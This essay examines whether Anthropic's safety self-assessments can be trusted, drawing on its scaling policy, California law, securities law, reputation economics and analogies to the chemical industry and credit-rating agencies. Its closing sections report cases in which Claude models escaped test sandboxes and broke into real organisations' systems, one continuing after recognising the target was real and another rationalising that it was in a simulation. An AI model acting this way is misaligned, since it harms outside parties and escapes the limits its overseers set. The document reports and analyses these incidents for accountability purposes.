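Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether each risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the officer interprets it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish each new version by the date it takes effect, but it doesn't have to notify outsiders in advance or get their agreement.

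In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several breaches of the first RSP. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a set of tests without updating the policy, and designed the tests in one domain without the required safety margin. It judged that all the breaches had posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval and dropped the fixed margin. These may have been sensible corrections to a first attempt, and outsiders might never have known about the breaches without the disclosure. But the same company wrote the rules, judged the breaches and changed the rules afterwards.

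Anthropic now also grades itself on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build a method that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It based this on its own comparison of its automated system with outsiders' findings between April and September. The result may be correct, but it is another self-assessment, so it isn't independent evidence that the company's other self-assessments are reliable.

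A pass can also become less informative if the developer is free to amend its threshold. In the invented population of 1,000 models, 100 were dangerous and 60 of those passed. Suppose the developer rewords its threshold so that 10 of the 40 dangerous models that failed now pass. The false-pass rate rises from 60% to 70%, and the chance that a model that passed is dangerous rises from 6.6% to 7.6%. Readers can allow for this only if they compare the old and new wording.

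Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its rivals to reword a threshold or find a way around it when a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but technically falls short. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had made seemingly good release decisions so far. If he is right, these decisions depend mostly on the companies' own judgement, which thresholds fixed in advance were supposed to constrain.

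Outsiders can check whether Anthropic follows some of the RSP's requirements, such as publishing a Risk Report within six months of the last one and marking redactions. Roughly once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though the review does not cover whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. Because so many people can compare the public report with the full one, concealing a serious danger would be riskier than if only a few executives had the full report. These rules help readers more than the promise to make a "strong argument", because Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong.

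### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

In the exchange Mowshowitz described, Amodei argued that Anthropic's commercially costly safety decisions in the year to October 2026 far outweighed the conduct Calvin had criticised. Each man chose his examples to make a point, and Amodei acknowledged that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for every item on his own list. The table sorts the decisions by whether a company that cared only about profit and reputation would probably have made them too.

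| Decision | Listed by | Would an insincere company have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology filters strict enough to block legitimate users | Amodei | Probably not to this extent |
| Public stand against the Pentagon in February 2026 | Amodei | Probably not |
| Delayed general release of Mythos-class models | Amodei | Perhaps, if the delay also advertised their power |
| Refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control | Amodei | Perhaps, to please the US government |
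| Support for state AI laws and for government power to block models | Amodei | Perhaps, if the rules would burden rivals more |
| Donation of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Amodei | Perhaps, for goodwill before the share sale |
| Support for limits on chip exports to China | Amodei | Quite possibly, since they hold back Chinese rivals |
| Long public reports on its models | Amodei | Yes, but perhaps with less damaging contents |
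| In-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals, and heavy use of Claude and computing power to speed up AI research | Calvin | Yes, as would a sincere company that wanted to stay at the frontier |
| Remark that safety is impossible "from second place" | Calvin | Yes, for the same reason |
| Withdrawal of the pledge to pause | Calvin | Yes, though a sincere company might too |
| Separate, weaker framework for legal compliance | Calvin | Yes, as would most companies with cautious lawyers |
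| Letter to Congress playing down Claude's hacking incidents | Calvin | Yes, and a sincere company would have less reason to |
| Draft federal bill overriding parts of state law | Calvin | Yes, and a sincere company would have less reason to |

Anthropic's biology filters are among the best evidence of sincerity. Amodei wrote that they block enough harmless work for biologists to joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own looser filters. An insincere company would also fear being blamed for an attack, but it would have little reason to be much stricter than its rivals. Anthropic also took a risk in its dispute with the Pentagon, when it could have given way and kept an important customer happy. The Indian Express reported that on the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its usage policies,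 which ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal activities.

These decisions show that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for its principles. They are weaker evidence that it reports test results truthfully, since a company can refuse a military contract and still interpret an ambiguous score in its own favour. Calvin's complaint about the letter to Congress is more relevant to whether it reports truthfully. In the letter, Anthropic attributed incidents in which Claude hacked into outsiders' systems to a misconfiguration, rather than treating them as evidence that the model had bad goals. It later walked the letter back. Anthropic had given legislators a favourable interpretation of its own model's behaviour, and that is the kind of bias that would produce a false pass.

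Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, by contrast, suggests candour. Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures alarming and thought Anthropic had no obligation to make them. He wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would choose to report them all. Damaging disclosures are better evidence of candour than a report's length, because an insincere company could publish hundreds of pages and leave them out.

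In June, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block model releases, but Calvin's last point was that the draft bill set an enormously high bar for using it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with support from an independent evaluator, and that Anthropic would revise the parts of the draft that overrode state law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz thought that Cimino had offered to adjust details without recognising the bill's central problem.

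Anthropic has since strengthened Amodei's case. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) noted that it had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Delays like these are more informative than promises because they set the company back immediately. They came less than two weeks after the share sale, when Anthropic no longer needed to attract buyers for the offering but still had a share price to protect.

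In the same proposal, Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This fits the third RSP, in which the company does less on its own than it recommends for everyone. A shorter wait is still a sacrifice if competitors don't wait at all, but a smaller one than the proposal might suggest.

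### The chemical industry's pledge

Too few companies have built frontier AI, and for too short a time, to test whether safety commitments change what developers do. The chemical industry has a longer record. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association required its members to commit to codes on matters such as pollution and preventing accidents. For more than a decade it did not require outside certification, and it had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

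In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. After Responsible Care began, its members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

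Firms that join such a programme may differ from those that stay out, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To estimate the effect of membership itself, they used factors that influenced a firm's decision to join but should not otherwise have affected its plants' pollution. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

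The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2005. Membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%.

One plausible explanation is that companies had their own reasons to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys equipment, injures staff and attracts attention at once, while slightly higher emissions mostly harm other people and are easy to overlook. On this view, a pledge helps a company act in its own interest, perhaps by spreading good methods, but does little to make it accept sacrifices for the benefit of outsiders. A safety commitment might then do more to protect Anthropic's models from theft than to make its published results more frank.

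An important weakness of the comparison is that plants reported their own pollution to the government, so members might have looked worse partly because they reported more fully. In that case, Responsible Care would have succeeded at what matters most here, which is full reporting. The studies do not settle this, but they show that a public commitment to safety is not enough to predict better conduct.

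### What the law adds

Some commitments now have legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each developer still writes its own framework and can change it, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment.

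The RSP remains voluntary. Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, so a breach of the RSP is not automatically a breach of the law. Calvin criticised this split and added that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended both the separate framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

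SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models, which could cover a system card or a Risk Report. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law therefore discourages concealment more than error or bias. A company would break it by reporting that a model had not reached CB-2 when it knew the model had, but would have a much better defence if its staff had persuaded themselves that an ambiguous result was a pass.

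Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, which is limited to $1 million per violation. That is trivial for a company worth around $2 trillion, but an investigation could also reveal internal records. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, which should make exposure more likely.

Anthropic's listing on the stock market exposes it to investor lawsuits, in which damages could far exceed the fines under SB 53. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a material false statement in its share-sale prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them. For later statements, such as those in a new system card, investors generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the false statement caused their losses.

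But much of a self-assessment is opinion, and courts treat opinions more leniently than statements of fact. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue if the company did not hold the opinion, or if it misled them by omitting facts about the opinion's basis. Anthropic would therefore face more legal risk for hiding a bad test result than for mistakenly concluding that a model fell short of a threshold. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on general statements about a company's values, so Anthropic's promise not to bend to business pressure would probably give shareholders little basis to sue.

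Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, not people a dangerous model might harm. Shareholders normally have a case only after the truth becomes public and the share price falls, so the threat of a lawsuit depends on someone discovering that a reported pass was false.

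## Whether having a reputation to lose keeps a developer honest

A company that wrongly passes its own model can lose money even if nobody sues, because customers who stop trusting it can buy from someone else. Economists compare a valuable reputation to a bond, a deposit that a person forfeits for breaking a promise. If Anthropic earns more because people trust it, the extra income serves as its deposit and gives it a financial reason to report truthfully, whatever its managers believe about AI.

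### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a company's reputation is valuable enough to keep it honest. They assumed that managers care only about wealth, not honesty itself, that buyers can't judge quality before they pay, and that no court will enforce a promise. They also assumed that if a company cheats one buyer, all the others hear of it and stop buying.

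Even with such well-informed buyers, a company will cheat if competition has pushed its price down to the cost of making a good product. It then earns nothing extra by being honest, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. For the company to stay honest, buyers have to pay a premium, and the future premiums it expects must be worth more than what it could gain by cheating once. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that the premium repays sellers for what they spent building a reputation.

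For a developer, honesty pays when

gain from a false pass < exposure chance × value of the future income that trust brings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust is worth $5 billion a year to a developer, and that income loses 10% of its present value for each year it is delayed. Trust from next year on is then worth 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 and so on, which adds up to $45 billion. If a false pass would gain the developer $10 billion and exposure would destroy all of that trust, cheating pays only when the chance of exposure is below about 22%. The expected loss from cheating is $22.5 billion if the chance is 50%, but only $2.25 billion if it is 5%.

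The same comparison affects how hard a developer looks for danger. Suppose it would never lie but can choose how thorough its tests are. If the tests miss a danger, it still gains the $10 billion and runs the same risk of exposure. If the chance of exposure is 50%, each missed danger leaves it $12.5 billion worse off on average, so better tests are worth paying for. If the chance is 5%, each one leaves it $7.75 billion better off on average, and a company that cared only about money would prefer not to find the danger.

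### Whether customers pay for a safety reputation

A premium of $5 billion a year would be about 7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That seems possible, but the evidence that customers pay for safety is mostly indirect. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its safety work. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by the research firm Forrester, lists trust alongside cost among the things that matter to business customers. Neither Amodei nor Forrester estimated how much more customers will pay.

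Anthropic expects its reputation to affect sales. Besides the general warning about its brand, it told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand more protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But this harm would come from sticking to a principle, so being known for principles can conflict with being an attractive supplier.

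A stand that hurts a company at first may still help it later. Eadicicco and Goldman (2026), in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, recalled that Apple faced heavy criticism when it refused to help investigators unlock a mass murderer's iPhone, and that privacy has since become central to its brand. Help Net Security's *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?* (2026) similarly described the public rallying around Anthropic over the Pentagon.

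Apple's customers were buying protection for their own data, though, and Anthropic's may want something similar. To detect misuse, Anthropic needs to monitor how people use its models, but many businesses want it to keep none of their data. Mowshowitz listed data retention among the likely reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular models and stronger competition. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that would store the data in infrastructure the customers controlled. The company announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that eligible customers could use two of its most capable models with no data retention until the system was ready. So at least some customers objected to a safety measure that inconvenienced them, and Anthropic accommodated them.

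If a developer falsely reported that its model had passed a biological weapons test, the people harmed would mostly not be its customers. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheated buyer leaves to avoid getting another bad product. A bank that uses Claude to review contracts gets the same service whether or not the model could also help a terrorist. The bank might leave anyway, out of disgust or because a company that misreports one thing may misreport others, but it has less reason of its own to leave than a cheated buyer does. The chemical companies in Responsible Care had a similar incentive problem, because their pollution mostly affected people other than their customers.

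Customers didn't leave Anthropic in large numbers after it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives some idea of what they notice. Help Net Security thought that Anthropic had softened the commitments that made it trustworthy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, describes a prediction market in which the odds of the policy ever leading to a pause fell from about a third to about 2% over successive revisions. Yet Anthropic reported revenue 1,300% higher than a year earlier, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Better models may have raised revenue enough to hide some loss of trust.

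itbb still argued that "visible safety gets paid", which may be right about public gestures. Even that is disputed. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, wrote that airlines found it worse to voice a fear about themselves than to say nothing. In any case, the accuracy of a system card is much less visible than a dispute with the Pentagon. The people most likely to read one closely include Anthropic's early allies in the safety movement, some of whom it was losing by late November, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). They probably account for very little of its revenue.

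### Whether outsiders would discover a false pass in time

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers discover a bad product by using it. But a customer can use Claude every day without learning whether it could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic may not know either, since it told investors that it might discover some capabilities only after releasing a model, according to The New Republic. It also warned that it may become less able to measure whether its models have the aims it intended as they get better at concealing their objectives, as Nolan reported. New models could also arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

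Reputation is a weaker deterrent when dishonesty is discovered late, even if discovery is certain. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), Shapiro showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay. If outsiders discovered the false pass in the example three years later than first assumed, the trust at stake would be worth only $32.8 billion when the developer made its decision. Honesty would then be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 30%. By the time of discovery, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times and could claim to have fixed its methods.

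*Quality-Ensuring Profits*, which extends Klein and Leffler's argument, shows that a few discerning buyers can be enough to keep a seller honest if the seller wants their business, even if other customers can't find the problem. Two customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic, and companies that large could presumably run serious tests of their own if Anthropic gave them enough access.

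Customers who lost trust could leave quickly, because most of them pay for what they use. Anthropic would still owe much of its computing bill, as NDTV Profit pointed out. The New Republic put Anthropic's computing commitments at $475 billion over the next decade, most of which the company can't cancel. In Klein and Leffler's analysis, costs that a company can't recover make it more careful, because it loses more when its customers leave. But the same bills make it expensive to hold back a profitable model.

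The most a developer can lose with its reputation is the future income it expects to earn. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors even the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a model wrongly passed its assessment and caused $1 trillion in damage, lost trust would cost the developer in the example only $45 billion. The developer's loss is therefore smallest relative to the harm in the catastrophic cases that Risk Reports are meant to address.

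### Whether one company would take the blame

Reputation also disciplines a company only if people know whom to blame. Klein and Leffler noted that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, and each firm has less reason to maintain its own quality. A brand helps because users know that Anthropic makes Claude. A company that claims to be safer than its rivals might even get more blame than they would for the same failure.

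But a disaster could also lead the public to distrust AI companies in general. Customers would then have no obviously safer rival, so the company at fault would lose less business to competitors. A developer could even lose trust it had earned because of its rivals' failures. Anthropic warned investors that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own precautions could not fully reduce.

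Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a scandal elsewhere wipes out the developer's premium, however the developer behaves. Each future year's premium is then worth 0.81 times the previous year's instead of 0.9 times, because the premium may have disappeared by then. The table shows how this risk and late discovery affect the example, with the gain from a false pass still at $10 billion.

| Situation | Value of the trust at stake | Exposure chance needed for honesty to pay |
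|---|---|---|
| Immediate discovery, no outside scandals | $45 billion | 22% |
| Discovery three years later | $32.8 billion | 30% |
| Immediate discovery, 10% yearly chance of an outside scandal | $21.3 billion | 47% |
| Discovery three years later, with the same chance of a scandal | $11.3 billion | 88% |

The figures are invented, but fairly modest changes to them shrink the bond quickly. A developer that expected the public to lose trust in its industry soon would have little financial reason to protect its own share of that trust.

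### What happened to the credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies have depended on trust for much longer than AI developers. Agencies such as Moody's and S&P rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and investors use the ratings to decide what to buy. The borrower usually pays for the rating, which gives the agency a reason to be generous. The agencies have long answered that they have to be careful because an unreliable rating would be worthless.

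The credit rating agencies' reputation had already suffered in 2001, when the energy company Enron went bankrupt after they had missed the precarious financing behind its accounts (Marandola, *Credit Rating Agencies*). They then gave top ratings to huge numbers of securities backed by risky American mortgages. Many of those securities collapsed in value when homeowners stopped paying. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry.

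Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, built a model to test whether concern for reputation could have stopped credit rating agencies from inflating ratings. They found that it disciplines an agency only when a large enough share of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products, since inflating a complex rating would put that other income at risk. Once complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lenient whatever its reputation, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. A plausible explanation is that an agency everyone already trusts has little to gain from more trust, but can charge a lot for inflated ratings that investors will believe. As evidence, they showed that the share of risky mortgage securities with a top rating had risen over the previous eight years, other things being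 equal.

Anthropic's position looks worse on the first count because it earns nearly all its income from the models it assesses. Its closest equivalent to simple products may be its less capable models, which it could keep selling if people lost trust only in its assessments of dangerous ones. The second result gives readers a reason not to keep trusting a developer more as its reputation improves. However, that result applies to a company that would cheat if it were profitable, and a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe might not cheat even then.

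Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* explains why a credit rating agency's standards can change even if its character doesn't. The value of its reputation depends on its fees, the chance that the securities it rates will default, and the competition for analysts. In a boom, fees are high, defaults are rare and good analysts are hard to keep, so careful work is harder and less rewarding. AI developers now face similar conditions, with fast-growing revenue and intense competition for researchers.

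In *Rating Agencies*, the economists Cole and Cooley argued that reputation does lead to sound ratings, and they blamed regulators' heavy reliance on ratings more than the agencies' incentives. A bank that needs a high rating to satisfy a rule has a reason to want one whether or not it believes the rating. Cole and Cooley also accepted that some distortion is unavoidable because borrowers can pay for a rating and then keep it private. AI developers can similarly withhold the results of any test that no law or policy requires them to publish.

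The law review article *Credit Rating Agencies* (2009) considered whether an agency knows if it can rate new kinds of products well. An agency that overestimates its methods can issue bad ratings even while trying to protect its reputation. The article proposed that agencies either disclose when a rating of a new product is of low quality or give up the profits from it. Anthropic already makes some disclosures of this kind by publishing weaknesses in its tests, but it keeps the revenue if a passing result turns out to be wrong.

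The agencies also survived. Borrowers were still paying for their own ratings when Mandel (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, defended the system as built on transparency and reputation. American regulators had recently held meetings about alternatives. All three main agencies had made similar mistakes, so borrowers who wanted a widely recognised rating had few other options. This suggests that exposure may cost a company much less than all its future premiums, especially when its competitors have failed in the same way.

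The main difference from a rating agency is that a developer judges its own product. An agency that refuses a high rating loses a fee, but a developer that fails its own model may have to delay or give up the revenue from the whole product. However, if the model later goes wrong, the developer faces legal claims and repairs as well as embarrassment, and its staff may be among the people in danger.

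Mortgage defaults were also much easier to notice than dangerous capabilities are. Investors could count the missed payments, and within a few years they knew the ratings had been wrong. People who want to make a weapon may never use a model that could help them, so its developer could be wrong about the model for years without anyone finding out.

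## Whether a safety brand makes danger costlier to admit

Anthropic's reputation for safety is supposed to keep it honest, but it may also give the company more reason than an ordinary company to soften bad news. If Anthropic truthfully reported that one of its models was dangerous, or that a safeguard had failed, some customers and legislators would conclude that it was less careful than it claimed. The same report from a company that had never claimed to be careful would disappoint fewer people.

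Anyone who thinks of reputation as a bond can reply that Anthropic would lose far more if it hid a danger and outsiders found out than if it admitted the danger. Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on how likely outsiders are to discover a hidden danger and how readily people forgive an admission.

### Comparing admission with concealment

Suppose a developer discovers that its model is dangerous. Its brand is worth B. If it admits the danger, it loses a fraction a of the brand and pays D for delaying the model. If it conceals the danger, outsiders discover this with probability p, and the developer then loses a fraction h of the brand. A company that cared only about money would compare

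cost of admission = aB + D

expected cost of concealment = phB

and would admit the danger when B(ph − a) > D.

In an invented example, admitting a danger destroys 20% of a brand's value and causes a delay that costs $10 billion, while being exposed for hiding it destroys 80%. A company with a $100 billion brand would lose $30 billion by admitting the danger and $80 billion if exposed, so it loses less on average by admitting only if the chance of exposure is above 37.5%. A company with a $20 billion brand would lose $14 billion by admitting and $16 billion if exposed, so its threshold is 87.5%. The table shows how much each company gains or loses by admitting the danger rather than hiding it.

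| Exposure chance | $100 billion brand | $20 billion brand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$22 billion | −$12.4 billion |
| 25% | −$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| 37.5% | 0 | −$8 billion |
| 50% | +$10 billion | −$6 billion |
| 87.5% | +$40 billion | 0 |

If the chance of exposure is 25%, the brand damage from admission equals the expected damage from concealment, so the brand's value makes no difference. Above 25%, a more valuable brand makes admission more attractive. Below 25%, neither company admits the danger, and the one with the more valuable brand would lose more by admitting it.

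A safety brand might also change a and h. If people expect better of Anthropic than of its rivals, an admission might destroy 40% of its brand. For the larger company in the example, admission would then be the better choice only if the chance of exposure were above 62.5%. If people took the admission as proof of care, it might destroy only 5%, and the required chance would fall to about 19%. Exposure might also do more damage to a company with a safety brand, because the company would look hypocritical as well as careless.

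The example somewhat understates the risk of concealment, because exposure would probably force a company to withdraw or delay the model too. If that also cost $10 billion, the chance of exposure needed to make concealment the worse choice would fall to about 33% for the larger brand and 54% for the smaller one.

The cost of delay matters most when the admission concerns a model the company wants to sell. Admitting a fault that the company has already fixed may not delay anything. D would then be zero, and both companies would admit the fault whenever the chance of exposure was above 25%. So a developer should find it easier to admit that an old safeguard failed than that its next model is too dangerous to release.

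Governments can encourage admission by reducing the penalty for it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, by Kaplow and Shavell, analyses schemes in which people who report their own violations pay a smaller, guaranteed penalty instead of risking a larger one. Violators have reason to report if the guaranteed penalty is no larger than the one they could expect on average by staying silent. In the example, if the exposure chance is 30%, concealment costs the larger company an expected $24 billion. Admission also means paying for the delay, so the company will admit the danger only if the damage to its brand is less than $14 billion. A regulator can promise Anthropic a smaller fine for admitting a danger, but nobody can promise that its customers will be less disappointed.

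### Whether people punish or forgive an admission

Car makers provide some evidence about that disappointment, because they regularly have to announce that their products are defective. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The liability of good reputation*, studied recalls in the American car industry and found that the market punished car makers with better reputations more heavily. This supports the theory that a defect hurts a well-regarded company more because buyers expected better, over the opposing theory that a good name protects the company because buyers are slow to change a favourable opinion.

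If the same is true of AI, Anthropic has more to fear from bad news than a company with a poor safety record. But recalls can involve either admission or exposure, because some car makers act on their own initiative and others act only after customers complain or regulators start asking questions. A good reputation may therefore increase the damage from both. Suppose it raises the damage from admission from 20% to 25% and from exposure from 80% to 100%. The company with the $100 billion brand would then admit the danger once the chance of exposure reached 35%, a slightly lower threshold than before. Heavier punishment favours concealment only if it falls mainly on companies that come forward.

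A safety brand could also lead a company to prevent faults. Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors*, expected car makers with weak or strong reputations to have more motive to reduce defects than those in between. His study of recalls supported this, with intermediate firms doing worst. That is encouraging for a company with a strong safety brand, but a company can have few recalls because it makes few defective cars or because it admits to few. The evidence is also thin because, as Rhee noted, most studies of reputation look at its benefits.

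Regulators have sometimes been more forgiving than car buyers. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives certain penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from these companies, and that the companies went on to comply better with the rules and improve their environmental performance. Toffel and Short therefore concluded that the leniency seemed justified.

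In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found that plants that committed to policing themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, and that regulators watched them less. But they found strong evidence of both effects only among plants with clean past records, and no evidence of either among plants with worse records.

These results look much better than the pollution figures for Responsible Care. One likely reason is that companies in the government programme had to admit a specific violation to an agency that could inspect them. Short, who studied plants covered by the Clean Air Act, said in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that companies keep their promises to police themselves under certain conditions, and that watching them works better than warning them.

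An admission from a developer with a good record may therefore be a sign of good management. But a plant's compliance record comes partly from government inspections, while much of Anthropic's safety record comes from Anthropic itself. Readers have more reason to see its admissions the same way when outsiders have checked its earlier claims.

Anthropic's dealings with the US government suggest that a safety brand can also make a developer's failures more damaging when they are exposed. In June 2026, the government imposed export controls on some of the company's most advanced models after a dispute over Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5. According to Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, Anthropic had promoted its testing and safeguards so heavily when it released Fable that officials were surprised when people got around the safeguards. This is one columnist's interpretation, and Anthropic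 and the administration were already in conflict over the Pentagon. If the columnist is right, Anthropic hurt itself by raising expectations it could not meet.

### The breaches disclosed in July

In July 2026, Anthropic had to decide how much to admit about its own tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests two days later, and by 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

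The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three days later. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic published quickly, but by then it had little to gain from staying silent. It had already told the organisations whose systems Claude had entered, and OpenAI's disclosure made it likely that legislators and journalists would ask other developers about their tests. Exposure was likely enough that even a company that cared only about money would probably have published. Anthropic's decisions to search 141,006 test runs and to contact the organisations are better evidence of its character than publication is, because until then the chance that anyone would connect the intrusions to Claude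 seems to have been low.

The timing reflects less well on Anthropic's ability to find faults. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out that the first incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. He wrote to Amodei that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). The August Risk Report argued that Anthropic would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. Mowshowitz objected that the company had overlooked these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

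Anthropic also left a set of test sessions out of its first search. In August it found a fourth breach in them, dating from January, and it disclosed the breach on 9 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The July account had therefore understated the number of breaches, apparently by mistake.

Anthropic's first description of the incidents, as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", was fairly favourable to its models. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into a fictional target. It argued that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

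But the same post contained evidence that could support a harsher conclusion than the company's. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. Another, Mythos 5, had reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said that this behaviour fell short of what it wanted. It also emphasised that its newest model had stopped once it realised that its target was real, but warned that three incidents were too few to show that newer models behaved better.

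### The letter to Congress

On 10 August, Casar led 21 members of Congress in asking Anthropic for more information, including the incident logs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August with the letter that Calvin later criticised, in which it blamed the incidents on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals.

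Anthropic had already taken another explanation seriously. Ten days before the letter, in its August Risk Report, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute seems to have influenced this decision more than the three July incidents did, and Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Even so, it told readers of a long technical report that such behaviour made it less certain about its models, then gave legislators a more reassuring explanation.

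A week after the letter, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as a security failure "as well as two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it continue. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. By 9 September, Anthropic had found both problems, to varying degrees, across the four incidents.

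The letter's wording may have been accurate. A model that recklessly pursues its assigned task may have no goal of its own, and Anthropic, which was still investigating, had seen no sign of one. But the July post had already reported the most troubling behaviour, and the letter acknowledged that Mythos 5 had recognised what its action would mean on the real internet. With these facts available, Anthropic chose the interpretation that reflected better on the model.

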